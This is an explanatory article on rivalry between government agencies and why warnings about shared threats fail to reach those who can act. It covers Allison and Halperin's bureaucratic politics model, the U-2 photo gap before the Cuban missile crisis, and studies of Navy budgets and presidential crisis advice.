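# Turf and rivalry between government agencies in responding to shared threats

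## How a warning travels between agencies, and where it can stop

Turf rivalry is competition between government agencies over tasks, money and standing. An agency here means any government body with its own staff, budget and legal tasks, such as a department, bureau or regulator. Its jurisdiction is the set of subjects on which it has legal authority to act. Its turf is the tasks and powers that its people treat as their own, whether or not the law gives them to that agency alone. Much of this rivalry is only wasteful, but it becomes dangerous when one agency discovers a threat that only another can stop, because the first must pass on what it knows and the second must believe it and act. Scholars and official inquiries have examined whether such rivalry contributed to the September 2001 attacks and to the lead in the drinking water of Flint, Michigan. The same question now arises about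 frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

The best-known theory of rivalry between agencies is bureaucratic politics, developed by the political scientists Graham Allison and Morton Halperin. It explains government decisions as the result of bargaining among officials with different positions and interests. Judging the theory requires some idea of what agencies bargain over and of the other reasons a warning might not reach the people who need it.

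### Where agencies get their powers

Governments divide their work among agencies partly because staff who do one thing for years get good at it, and partly because an agency inspects an industry better if it does not also promote that industry. The division also arises because legislatures tend to create agencies one at a time, in response to whatever problem is pressing, and seldom reorganize them all. The US Congress began in 1789 with three departments, for foreign affairs, war and the treasury (Garvey and Stiff, 2023, *Congress's Authority to Influence and Control Executive Branch Agencies*).

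The US Constitution sets up no agencies, and an agency generally has only the authority that Congress delegates to it. Congress can later widen that authority, narrow it or let it expire. No agency may spend money without an appropriation, a law that grants a sum for a stated purpose and period, and Congress can attach conditions or forbid spending on a particular activity. The president nominates most agency heads, and the Senate confirms them.

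On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court made it easier to remove agency heads. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it struck down, by six votes to three, the rule that a president needed cause to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection and competition regulator. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions without cause too. The governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, keep their protection.

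An agency's principal is the person or body that gives it powers and money and can take them away. US agencies have two principals, the president and Congress, who may want different things. In a parliamentary system, a minister who answers to the legislature usually has the president's role. Courts can also overrule an agency, but only after someone sues. The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Court Orders Against the Executive Branch* (2025) describes how, on January 31, 2025, a federal judge in Rhode Island barred the administration from freezing certain funds to a group of states. Within ten days, the states alleged that the administration had not complied.

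An agency keeps its autonomy, its freedom to pursue its own priorities without interference from other bodies, only as long as its principals allow it, so its leaders have reason to guard it. Someone above two quarrelling agencies can nearly always settle the dispute if they hear of it in time. An instruction from the president can be much faster than a new statute, which needs both houses of Congress and, normally, the president's signature, and is therefore a poor remedy for a danger that is weeks away.

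### Who investigates afterwards

Inspectors general are one of two kinds of official investigator who provide much of what outsiders know about failed warnings in the United States. They work inside agencies but report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. They audit programmes, investigate misconduct and can demand documents. Federal statutes provide for 70 of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), and most have no authority outside their own agency. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies is an exception and covers all of them. An inspector general who looks into a lost warning will therefore often see only what happened at the sender's agency or only what happened at the recipient's. Their independence is also limited. President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A judge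 later found that the dismissals broke the law, which requires notice to Congress, but held that she had no power to reinstate the eight who had sued, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which dates from 1921, is Congress's auditor. By its own account (GAO, 2019), it examines how agencies spend public money and advises lawmakers and agency heads, often on the basis of its own fieldwork. It can study a dozen agencies at once but cannot compel any of them to act, because it has no enforcement powers, as Government Executive's *Under fire, GAO explains its mission to Congress* (2025) points out. GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) on duplication and cost savings counts 2,003 recommendations to agencies since 2011, and the agencies had still carried out 74 per cent of them.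 Congress had carried out 43 per cent of the 145 recommendations that GAO made to it.

The law requires GAO to search every year for programmes that duplicate one another. Its reports are therefore useful for finding cases where agencies get in each other's way, but they are poor evidence of how often agencies cooperate without trouble.

### Four steps from danger to action

A shared threat is a danger that no single agency has both the information and the authority to deal with. Infectious disease is a standard example, and GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2023) lists it with climate change among the problems that require several federal agencies to work together. GAO's auditors accept that a complex task may need more than one agency, but they criticize overlap that nobody manages.

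A warning is a message that a specific harm is likely, sent to someone who could act to prevent it. For a warning about a shared threat to do any good, four things have to happen:

1. Detection: someone finds the danger and understands it.
2. Sending: the finding reaches an agency that can act.
3. Belief: people at that agency accept that the danger is real.
4. Action: they use their authority in time.

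Scholars of intelligence, who have studied warnings longest, divide the process a little differently. Proctor (2025), in *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, a review of a book of 16 case studies, reports that the book's editors recognise two types of failure: either the intelligence service does not detect and communicate the threat, or policymakers do not act on the warning. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, uses three dimensions: analysis, communication, and the receptivity of decision-makers. Both schemes are slightly too coarse for studying rivalry. The book's first type includes both an agency that never found the threat and one that found it and kept quiet. Only the second could be withholding, which means not passing on information that another agency could use, whatever the motive. Ikani's third dimension covers both leaders who do not believe a warning and leaders who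 believe it but are unsure whose job it is to respond.

Ikani's main argument still holds under this finer division. Warnings succeed by degrees, and the same warning can succeed with one recipient and fail with another. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, US intelligence agencies predicted the invasion in detail, and the Biden administration believed them. The American warnings also reached the French and German governments, but neither was convinced. The invasion even caught the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service in Kyiv.

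The steps also overlap. When several agencies each hold a fragment of the picture, nobody can detect the danger until one of them shares what it has. Delay at any step leaves less time for the last one. Ikani cites the final messages about a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, which arrived on the morning of December 7, 1941, when it may have been too late for effective military action.

### The Institute and the Regulator

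Suppose a country has a Materials Institute, a science agency with good laboratories but no power to give orders, and a Pipeline Regulator, which has no laboratories but is the only body that can order a gas pipeline to close. In October, the Institute's tests show that a seal widely used on the country's pipelines cracks in hard frost. The Institute has detected the danger about two months before hard frost usually comes, in December.

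The warning may never leave the Institute. Its director has spent the year resisting a plan to move the test laboratory into the Regulator, and expects that an early warning about the seals would let the Regulator announce the discovery and strengthen its claim to the laboratory. The director tells the staff to wait for the journal article, due in January, which delays the warning without anyone lying or breaking a rule.

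A warning can also stop because of discounting, which means giving it less weight because of who sent it. For example, the Institute might write to the Regulator at once, but the chief engineer there might remember that the Institute's report last year embarrassed the Regulator in front of the legislature, assume the letter is another bid for money, and file it. If a university had sent the same results, the engineer would have called the pipeline companies that afternoon.

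The Regulator's engineers might also check the figures, agree that the seals will crack, and still do nothing useful. Closing pipelines based on the Institute's tests would concede that the Institute has a say in pipeline safety, so the Regulator instead hires a contractor to repeat the tests, which takes until February.

In all three versions, a pipeline bursts in December. A newspaper reader would learn roughly the same story from each, that one agency knew of the danger and another could have acted, but no one acted.

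### Three things that look like rivalry

The same outline fits several explanations that involve no rivalry. Perhaps the Institute's staff assumed that the seal's manufacturer had already told the Regulator, while the Regulator's staff thought seals were a matter for the product-safety office. Each side would have been glad for the other to take charge. GAO reported a similar problem in April 2025. It found that 13 federal agencies were working against consumer scams with no national strategy and no joint effort to count the victims, and it recommended that the FBI lead the development of a strategy. Naming a leader is a sensible way to close a gap in responsibility, but it would do less to reduce rivalry, because the other twelve agencies could resist the leader. Gaps can also open inside a single department. In February 2026, GAO reported that the US health department had no formal means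 of coordinating its two main emergency-preparedness programmes, one for public health departments and one for hospitals, although such means had existed before 2020.

Or the law may have prevented the Institute from sharing its results, if the manufacturer supplied the seals for testing under a statute that forbids disclosure. Real laws impose similar restrictions, usually for good reasons. The US Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act restricts computerised comparisons of records across agencies, and it also applied to inspectors general until Congress exempted them in 2016. Before then, an inspector general who missed a fraud that showed up only across two agencies' files may have been willing to look but restricted by the Act.

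The last possibility is that the two agencies disagreed in good faith. The Institute froze its seals for three days at a temperature that the Regulator's engineers believe a buried pipe never reaches. The engineers may be wrong, but they have read the evidence and have a reason for their view. A regulator that closed a pipeline after every alarming letter would also keep interrupting the gas supply. People who study failed warnings tend to underrate good-faith disagreement because they know how the story ended. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2020), in *Warning about War*, dispute the habit of blaming decision-makers for being unreceptive and lacking political will. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded*, an account of their project, suggests that earlier writers may have exaggerated how good the warnings were and underestimated how hard it is to know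 whom to believe.

Even a recipient that discounts a warning may be judging the evidence honestly, if it distrusts the source because of past errors rather than because the source is a competitor. According to Ikani, French and German doubts about the American warnings in 2022 drew on the intelligence failure over Iraq two decades earlier and on the American surprise at the fall of Kabul months before.

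### How to tell them apart

An investigator can separate these four explanations by looking for evidence that only one of them predicts. All four predict a burst pipeline and an unanswered letter, so neither helps. The most informative comparison keeps the information the same and changes the other party.

| Explanation | What should turn up if it is correct | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
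| Rivalry | The Institute shares the finding with bodies that do not compete with it, or the Regulator accepts the same finding from a university | Staff treat competitors and everyone else alike |
| Nobody feels responsible | Records on each side show people assuming that someone else had the matter in hand | Both agencies claim the task |
| Legal bar | A specific rule covers the information, and sharing begins once the legislature lifts it | The Institute shares the same information with others to whom the rule applies equally |
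| Honest disagreement | Experts with no stake in either agency also differ, and new data change minds | Objections disappear when the same data arrive under another name |

In a real case, more than one of the table's explanations can be true, and one can serve as cover for another. An official who dislikes the Regulator, for example, may use a confidentiality rule as an excuse to withhold a warning. Officials also seldom record their motives. Ikani used 23 public records on three cases to establish which warnings were sent, when, and to whom. This method shows where a warning stopped, but explaining why it stopped there also requires comparing how the same people treated someone else.

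Proctor reports a complaint by two intelligence scholars, Rose McDermott and Uri Bar-Joseph, that the literature dwells on failures and neglects successes. Successes are hard to see because a warning that averts a disaster can look afterwards like a false alarm. This is a serious gap for claims about rivalry. Investigators who go through the papers of two neighbouring agencies after a disaster will probably find some resentment, but it does not explain the failed warning if it was just as strong in the years when warnings got through.

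## The bureaucratic politics model of Allison and Halperin

In October 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union agreed that month to remove the missiles. Allison (1969), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, explained the blockade in three ways, each based on a different idea of what a government is. He expanded the article into a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971. His third explanation became the theory of bureaucratic politics. In the theory's best-known story about turf, also from the crisis, the CIA and the Air Force argued for days over who should fly the plane that found the missiles.

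### Three explanations of the blockade

Allison observed that most writers on foreign policy treat a state as if it were one person. The state has goals, compares its options and picks the one that serves those goals best, so explaining an act means finding the goal that made it sensible. He called this Model I, and later writers call it the rational actor model. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers considered six responses: doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, an invasion, an air strike on the missiles alone, and a blockade. According to this model, the United States chose the blockade because it was firm without being rash. It left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and any clash would take place in the Caribbean, where American forces were far stronger.

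Model II, organisational process, treats a government as a loose collection of large organisations, each with its own routines. Hundreds of people can act together only if they have rehearsed, so leaders can choose only among things that these organisations already know how to do. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first preferred the air strike. They left the details to the Air Force, whose planners began with an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba and came back with about 500 sorties. American manuals classed the Soviet missiles as "mobile", which implied that some might move before the bombers arrived, and the Air Force's commander would promise no better than 90 per cent success. Nobody established that moving a missile took six days until the following week, after Kennedy had chosen the blockade.

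In Model III, bureaucratic politics, the people at the top share power and want different things, so what the government does depends on who argues for what, and how well. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, feared a nuclear war and settled on the blockade as the mildest response that President Kennedy would accept. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, compared a surprise air strike to Pearl Harbor. Theodore Sorensen, the president's counsel, joined them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA's director, John McCone, wanted the strike, but Allison thought the president trusted the other group more. Robert Kennedy later said that if six of the fourteen people involved had been president, "the world might have been blown up".

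All three accounts end with American ships around Cuba. They disagree about what it would have taken to get a different decision.

| Model | Why there was no air strike | What would have changed the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Rational actor | It carried more risk than a blockade for the same goal | Different costs, such as a weaker American navy in the Caribbean |
| Organisational process | The Air Force had no plan for a small strike | A rehearsed plan for a small strike, with the same advisers and the same stakes |
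| Bureaucratic politics | The advisers whom Kennedy trusted most opposed it | Different people in the room, with the same facts and the same plans |

Nobody can rerun the Cuban missile crisis to see which of Allison's three accounts is right, and he described them as exercises in generating hypotheses more than in testing them.

### How the bargaining works

Morton Halperin had worked in the Pentagon in the late 1960s and had seen much of this bargaining himself. In *Bureaucratic Politics*, Allison and Halperin (1972) merged the model of routines into the model of bargaining. In the merged model, officials bargain over what to do, while routines limit their choices and shape how agencies carry them out. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, thought the merger was probably a step in the wrong direction, because nobody had yet stated clearly what either model assumed.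 Allison and Halperin contrasted the bargaining approach with the rational actor model to bring out the differences, but noted that a reader need not choose between them.

Penn State World Campus' course outline *The Essence of Decision (Allison 1971)* reduces the bargaining model to four questions: who plays, what determines each player's stand, what determines each player's influence, and how these combine to produce a decision.

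The players in the model are individuals who hold particular jobs. In American foreign policy they include the president, the main cabinet secretaries, the CIA director, the military chiefs and the national security adviser, each with a personal staff. Lower-ranking officials draft most proposals, and their main difficulty is getting busy superiors to look at them. Members of Congress, journalists and interest groups join in when an issue concerns them.

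A player's stand on an issue comes largely from the player's job, an idea Allison made famous with the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit". When Congress examined the B-36 bomber, an admiral called the plane a bad gamble with national security, while the civilian head of the Air Force said it could destroy targets that an army might need years to reach. Allison thought that an official's job reliably predicts such stands on budgets and weapons purchases, a claim that researchers have since tested with surveys and archives. He also recognized the influence of what he called baggage, the temperament, convictions and old promises that people bring to a job.

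Stakes are what a player can win or lose. Officials usually have several at once: the national interest as they see it, their agency's fortunes, the welfare of friends and their own career. Halperin paid particular attention to an agency's stake in its "essence", the work its people believe it exists to do.

An official's influence depends on formal authority, expertise and allies, and on the skill and will to use them. It also depends on reputation, which suffers when the official fights and loses, so officials save their efforts for issues they expect to win. An official with an unwelcome warning to give therefore has a reason to keep quiet, even if the evidence is good.

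An action channel is the regular route by which a government takes a particular kind of action. For example, the Pentagon buys weapons through the annual budget, and an embassy's request for instructions goes through a set round of clearances. The channel determines who takes part, at what stage, and whose staff carry out the result. This may be the model's most useful idea for understanding warnings about shared threats, because an agency outside the channel can be right about a danger while nobody inside has a duty to listen.

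In this model, a government decision is a resultant, a term from physics for the combined effect of several forces pulling in different directions. It may be something that no player would have chosen. Halperin's 1974 book, *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*, uses the example of the American decision to build a missile defence. In September 1967 McNamara gave a speech on why a defence against Soviet missiles would be futile, and then announced a small system aimed at China. Someone using the rational actor model would look for the strategic reason to defend against China alone, but Halperin looked at the people involved. The military chiefs and their allies in Congress wanted a large system, McNamara wanted none, and President Johnson did not want to break with either side.

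### The missing photographs of western Cuba

The U-2, a plane that took photographs from very high altitude, was the best means the United States had of finding missiles in Cuba. According to Allison, an interagency committee decided on October 4, 1962, to send one over the west of the island, but no flight succeeded until October 14. The Defense Department argued that because a plane was now more likely to be shot down, the pilot should be a uniformed officer and the Air Force should take over the flights. The CIA replied that it should fly the mission because this was an intelligence operation, and that its U-2s were better at evading anti-aircraft missiles. The State Department pressed for something less risky, such as drones. The Air Force won on October 9. Allison thought that an Air Force plane might have tried that day and turned back after its engine failed, and that a second round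 of argument ended with Air Force pilots learning to fly the CIA's planes. He considered the delay almost inevitable, because many jobs don't clearly belong to one agency and "vigorous organizations are imperialistic".

Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, pointed out that even on Allison's evidence the quarrel explained only the five days of delay to October 9, and that engine trouble and bad weather explained the rest. He also noticed a longer and more important delay before October 4. Holland (2005), in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, later used declassified records to reconstruct that period.

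| Date in 1962 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 22–23 | McCone tells Kennedy that he suspects the Soviet Union will put offensive missiles in Cuba |
| August 29 | A U-2 crosses the whole island and finds anti-aircraft missiles |
| September 9 | A U-2 with a Taiwan-based pilot is lost over China |
| September 10 | Senior officials restrict flights over Cuba |
| September 17–18 | Recognisable missile equipment reaches San Cristóbal, in the west |
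| October 4 | McCone protests against the restrictions |
| October 9 | Kennedy approves one short flight over the west |
| October 14 | The flight takes place |
| October 15 | Analysts identify the missiles |

The August 29 flight was too early to find the offensive missiles. A picture from that day in the National Security Archive's *Photo Gallery* shows no construction at San Cristóbal. The next chance to look closely at western Cuba was lost on September 10, at a meeting in the office of McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, was negotiating with the Soviet Union over Berlin and did not want another incident. He argued that losing a plane over Cuba could also endanger the right to fly along its coast. Bundy supported him. Both men distrusted the CIA after the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba it had organised in 1961, and Bundy had asked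 that morning whether anyone planning the flights might want to provoke an incident.

McCone was on his honeymoon in France. His deputy, Marshall Carter, had less standing and accepted Rusk's proposal to replace the remaining September flight with four safer ones. Two would stay over international waters and two would cross small parts of central and eastern Cuba. The four flights found no missiles. They took until October 7 because it was hurricane season and the CIA cancelled flights when the forecast was for more than 25 per cent cloud.

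On October 4 McCone, now back in Washington, presented a map showing how much of Cuba had not been photographed. In Holland's account, officials at the meeting still did not approve a flight over western Cuba, and the State Department obtained another study of alternatives to the U-2, due on October 9. If Holland is right, Allison's ten-day gap between decision and flight starts five days too early, and any quarrel over pilots in those first five days was not delaying an approved flight. Holland attributes the last five days to the weather and the time needed to train an Air Force pilot on the CIA's more powerful U-2.

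A U-2 could have photographed the missile equipment from about September 17, but none did until 27 days later. The CIA and the Air Force did not begin to argue until 17 of those days had passed. Krasner and Holland place the argument's effect in different halves of the remaining ten days, but on either account it delayed the flight by about five days at most, and the weather may have caused some of that delay.

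Holland published in the CIA's own journal and took some of his detail about the September meeting from a CIA photo analyst's memoir, which could bias his account towards the agency. But the dates and the restrictions rest largely on official records, and he is hard on Carter.

The correction removes most of the story's value as an illustration of turf. Rusk was worried about a diplomatic disaster, not trying to take over the U-2. The risk was real. In October the CIA's own expert put the chance of losing a plane over Cuba at one in six. Kennedy, the agencies' principal, approved the new flight plan the next day. This looks more like honest disagreement and a political leader's choice than two agencies fighting over a task.

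Some of what happened inside the CIA fits the theory better. According to Allison, Carter was reluctant to pass on McCone's worried telegrams from France because he knew how coldly Kennedy had received the same suspicions in August. The agency also stopped requesting riskier flights once its staff understood that they would be refused. Bundy could therefore say later that the president had approved every request, and an investigator with only the requests and approvals would find no evidence of a restriction.

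In late September, CIA officers who ran secret operations against Cuba had an agent's report of secret work near San Cristóbal. They briefed Colonel John Wright of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, and asked him to request a flight, because they feared that other officials would discount a request from the CIA. This is good evidence that they expected discounting, but nobody sent the same request under the CIA's name, so it is impossible to know whether they were right. The arrangement also misled later readers, because Allison wrote in his article that Wright and his colleagues believed by September 27 that missiles were going into San Cristóbal, but did not mention who had briefed them.

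### Whether presidents are trapped

Krasner mainly objected that Allison had made the president look like one player among many. Presidents choose most of the other players and can dismiss them. They also decide who gets to speak to them, as Kennedy did when he relied on his brother, whose job gave him no claim to a role in the crisis. On October 27, after a U-2 was shot down over Cuba, Kennedy overruled his advisers' decision to bomb an anti-aircraft site. Krasner also doubted that officials' jobs determined which policies they supported, even in the case Allison chose. The defence secretary was among the most cautious advisers, while Sorensen and Robert Kennedy were loyal to the president rather than to any department. If these men acted on values they brought to their jobs, then their positions explain little of what they did.

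Krasner also had a moral objection. If the bureaucracy makes policy, voters have no reason to punish a president for it. He thought writers on the Vietnam War had already begun to excuse Kennedy and Johnson in this way, and that leaders may prefer to seem ineffectual rather than evil.

The political scientist Robert Art argued in 1973 that senior officials often share a view of the world, which leaves them little to bargain over. Bendor and Hammond quote his examples of Korea and the Dominican Republic, where the president's advisers agreed on using force once they believed nothing less would work. Art added that when advisers disagree, the president has more freedom to choose.

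These objections are strong for decisions a president makes personally, but weaker for other decisions. Krasner accepted that agencies can set policy when the president is not paying attention. He also found Allison more convincing on how agencies carry out orders than on how presidents choose. Allison had calculated from ships' positions that the Navy kept its blockade line farther from Cuba than Kennedy had ordered, though he admitted his account was partly speculative. Bendor and Hammond cite a 1975 study by Wilfrid Kohl, which compared several models of how presidents deal with their subordinates and found that bureaucratic politics flourished mostly when the president and his aides paid little attention or had no clear preference.

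Many warnings begin with the sender trying to interest someone who is busy with other things. Agencies that share a goal can still fight over turf. In October 1962 the CIA and the Air Force both wanted the flight over western Cuba but disagreed about whose pilot should make it. But the longer delay, in September, happened while Kennedy was watching Cuba closely, with an election two months away.

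### Whether the model predicts anything

Bendor and Hammond taught from *Essence of Decision* for years and credited it with making the study of bureaucracy more scientific, but they objected to its logic. They sorted possible models by the number of decision-makers, whether their goals conflict, how rational they are and how much they know. Allison's models of routines and of bargaining could both describe many imperfectly rational people pursuing conflicting goals with incomplete information. When the models overlap in this way, an analyst cannot tell which one the evidence supports.

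They also thought that Allison had made the rational actor too easy to beat. His version pays little attention to uncertainty and has no formal place for the opponent's reply. To show what was missing, they imagined a game in which the Soviet Union decides whether to place missiles in Cuba while the United States decides how carefully to look. Close inspection is worth 1 to the United States if there are missiles and −1 if there are none. Casual inspection is worth −1 if there are missiles and 2 if there are none. If *p* is the probability that the Soviet Union places missiles, the expected values are:

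- close inspection: *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1
- casual inspection: −*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 3*p*

Looking casually and looking closely are equally good for the United States when *p* is 3/5. If *p* is lower, the United States does better to look casually, but the Soviet Union would then want to place missiles. Looking closely is better when *p* is higher, and the Soviet Union would then hold back. The only stable outcome is for both sides to act unpredictably. The payoffs are invented, so the 3/5 means nothing in itself. But the game shows that a rational government would sometimes fail to look closely, so a gap in the photographs is not by itself a sign of bureaucratic trouble.

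Allison expected organisations that follow simple routines to behave predictably, with tomorrow much like today. Bendor and Hammond replied that simple rules can produce very complicated behaviour. One of their examples takes a number *x* between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 3.7 × *x* × (1 − *x*). Starting from 0.4, the sequence runs 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444, and continues without settling down, so each value is a poor guide to the next even though the rule stays the same.

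Bendor and Hammond argued that the bargaining model includes so many kinds of player, stake, skill and channel that an analyst can seldom tell which one mattered. The model also does not explain why a president would need to bargain with people he can dismiss. They suggested that subordinates may have allies in Congress or may know things the president does not, but said Allison had made little use of either reason. He also did not distinguish people with different goals from people who share a goal but disagree about how to achieve it. In Allison's own account, Kennedy made the final choice himself, which is hard to reconcile with the model's view of decisions as resultants that nobody intended.

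The case of the Cuban photographs shows the practical problem with this looseness. The bargaining model fits both the quarrel over pilots and Rusk's caution about Berlin, although only the quarrel was about turf. Allison and Halperin could fairly answer that they never claimed to have a tested theory, since they said they meant "model" as a conceptual scheme. Used that way, the model is a good guide to where to look, but an analyst who finds bargaining in every case has learned little about whether it changed the result.

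The political scientist David Welch complained in 1992 that, after two decades, scholars had applied the models much more often than they had tested them. Hoyt lists him with Bendor and Hammond among the critics, but still calls bureaucratic politics the most visible and most fully developed framework for studying how small groups make foreign policy.

The second edition of *Essence of Decision*, by Allison and the historian Philip Zelikow, appeared in 1999. Zelikow had helped to edit Kennedy's secret recordings of his meetings during the Cuban missile crisis, so the new edition could draw on what the advisers had said. It kept the three models and renamed the second "organizational behavior". The Stanford historian Barton Bernstein concluded in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the new edition neither explained the crisis nor resolved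 some of the conceptual problems of the first.

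## Do officials' views follow their agency's interests?

"Where you stand depends on where you sit" is the part of the bargaining model that researchers can test most directly, because an official's job and an official's advice both leave records. But people use the saying for at least three different claims:

- The strong claim is that the job fixes what an official wants, so anyone who knows the job can predict the advice.
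- The weaker claim is that the job pushes an official's preferences in one direction, while temperament, convictions and the facts of the case push too.
- The informational claim is that the job decides what an official learns and reports, whatever the official wants.

Suppose the director of the Materials Institute leaves to run the Pipeline Regulator. If the strong claim is right, the director will soon argue that the test laboratory belongs to the Regulator. If the weaker claim is right, the director is more likely to change their mind in this way, but may not. If the informational claim is right, the director may keep the old opinion about the laboratory, but will now hear about gas supply every day and rarely about cracked seals.

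### Navy chiefs and their branches

Rhodes (1994), in *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?*, tested the bargaining model on the US Navy, where it was unusually likely to succeed. Naval officers belong to informal "unions" of aviators, submariners and surface sailors, which compete for money and promotions. The Navy's top officer, the chief of naval operations, comes from one of these unions and has great influence over which ships and aircraft the Navy buys. Presidents seldom interfered, so Krasner's objection that presidents can overrule everyone else has little force here. Rhodes found no sign in Lyndon Johnson's presidential papers that Johnson ever considered the overall makeup of the Navy, although much of the fleet was about to become obsolete at once. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a surface officer who served as chief, even claimed in his memoirs to have corrected his three predecessors' bias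 towards aviation.

If a chief's branch matters, aircraft should get a larger share of the Navy's procurement money under an aviator. Rhodes tested this on the 33 budgets from fiscal year 1956 to 1988, using a regression that controlled for wars and any long-run trend. Having an aviator in charge made no detectable difference. The only statistically significant result was that the share going to aircraft fell over time. That share averaged 34.5 per cent under Zumwalt and 35.5 per cent under his three predecessors, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Zumwalt's average was slightly higher than the 31.6 per cent under his immediate predecessor.

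Rhodes also examined the tonnage of new ships and yearly changes in the fleet's make-up, and again found almost nothing that the model would predict. The one oddity was that the Navy built fewer surface warships under submariners but did not build more submarines. That result is hard to interpret because no submariner ran the Navy between the end of 1947 and 1982, and by then Admiral Hyman Rickover, the powerful head of its nuclear reactor programme and a champion of submarines, had been forced out. Rhodes thought that officers' ideas about what naval war is like explained changes in the fleet better than their branch interests did.

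These results are strong evidence against the version of the claim that Allison needed, in which powerful officials want what their position dictates and get it. But budgets show only outcomes, and a chief could have fought hard for his own branch and lost. Civilian leaders also chose chiefs with the rivalry in mind. They picked Zumwalt partly because he was not an aviator, and on other occasions they seem to have preferred moderates, so the most partisan admirals may never have got the job. The 33 budgets also came from only about ten chiefs, too few to reveal a small effect.

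There are signs of favouritism in areas that Rhodes's regressions did not cover, such as promotions. He cites a story from John Lehman, a former navy secretary, about Admiral Carlisle Trost, a submariner who became chief in 1986. According to Lehman, Trost made sure that 80 per cent of eligible submariners rose to captain, compared with about half of surface sailors and aviators. Lehman was hardly a neutral witness, since he had spent years fighting senior admirals over control of the Navy. Still, his story is a reason not to reject the weaker claim based on procurement figures alone.

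### What presidents heard in 61 crises

The Navy study provides little evidence about what officials tell their superiors, which matters more for warnings. Schub (2022), in *Informing the Leader*, collected the advice that American presidents from Eisenhower to Carter received on 61 occasions when they considered using force. He used 382 memos to the president and records of meetings the president attended, containing 5,404 separate statements by 176 people. He compared the State Department with the CIA, the White House staff, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the civilians at the Defense Department.

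Schub labelled 475 passages by hand according to whether they were about an adversary's military, such as the number and location of its forces, or its politics, such as divisions at home or its willingness to go on fighting. A research assistant gave 82 per cent of the passages the same label. Schub then used the passages to train a program, which reproduced his labels 88 per cent of the time in tests. The program scored each agency's advice in each crisis from 0 (wholly military) to 1 (wholly political).

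State Department officials scored at least 0.09 higher than the rest on average. The gap was sometimes far larger. After North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, the Joint Chiefs and the Defense Department averaged 0.35, while the State Department averaged 0.89. Defense officials were comparing air strikes with mining North Korea's harbours, while State Department officials were considering how the Soviet Union would react and how North Korea would answer a diplomatic approach.

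State Department officials also sounded less sure of themselves. Words such as "possibility" and "approximately" made up 5.6 per cent of their advice, against 5.0 per cent for the other agencies. The difference nearly disappeared when the subject was strongly military, which suggests that diplomats are not simply more hesitant people. Schub thinks the main reason is that an adversary's politics are harder to observe than its tanks, and that specialists best understand the limits of their own knowledge. Before the American intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1965, Defense officials were certain that two divisions or fewer could stabilise the country, but a State Department official pointed out that nobody yet knew which side the troops outside the capital would take.

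On policy, however, the agencies hardly differed overall. For each crisis, Schub judged by hand whether civilians at the State Department or at the Defense Department had favoured the more aggressive course. Defense was more aggressive in 30 per cent of the crises and State in 25 per cent, with no real difference in the rest. Individual officials also changed their positions while in the same job. In 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, approved of bombing Cambodia and the secretary of state, William Rogers, opposed it. Three years later Rogers consented to B-52 strikes on industrial sites in Hanoi and Haiphong, and Laird opposed them.

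This is good evidence for the informational claim and against the strong one, but it does not rule out the weaker claim. With 61 crises, a gap of five percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 19 points either way, so the Defense Department could have had a moderate tendency towards force that Schub's sample was too small to detect.

Scholars also dispute whether Schub measured the right thing. Some argue that the State Department's interests vary from crisis to crisis and can favour force. Schub replies that the theory then predicts nothing, because an analyst can always find an interest to explain whatever an official recommended. He is right, but aggressiveness is still a poor measure of turf. The CIA and the Air Force quarrelled over the U-2 pilots, but a scale running from peaceful to aggressive would record them as agreeing, because both wanted the flight.

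Schub could use only documents that the government had released, and the Pentagon and the CIA release theirs more slowly than the State Department does. His spot checks against presidential libraries suggested that few important documents were missing. A bigger problem is that he studied what people said in front of the president. Presidents expect advisers to keep to their own subjects. Barack Obama, for example, reportedly criticised his secretary of state, John Kerry, for bringing him military plans for Syria. Officials may therefore have known a good deal more than the records show.

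Officials may also behave differently when the president is not in the room. Monten and Bennett (2010), in *Models of Crisis Decision Making and the 1990–91 Gulf War*, studied a war that had the president's full attention at a time when agencies were fighting over shrinking budgets. They found that bureaucratic politics mattered less in crises, and that it best explained the behavior of mid-level career officials and how options took shape before they reached the top. Malis and Thrall (2025), in *Diplomatic Capacity and International Cooperation*, make the related argument that diplomats' own preferences count for more when domestic politics takes up their leaders' time. Schub allows that agencies' narrow interests may be more visible in their internal communications. This reservation is important because a warning usually starts several levels below the president.

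### Whether jobs change people or people choose jobs

If an agency's staff do share an outlook, they may have acquired it on the job, or people who already held it may have applied to work where it was common. Neither Rhodes nor Schub could separate these possibilities, because governments do not appoint admirals or secretaries of state at random.

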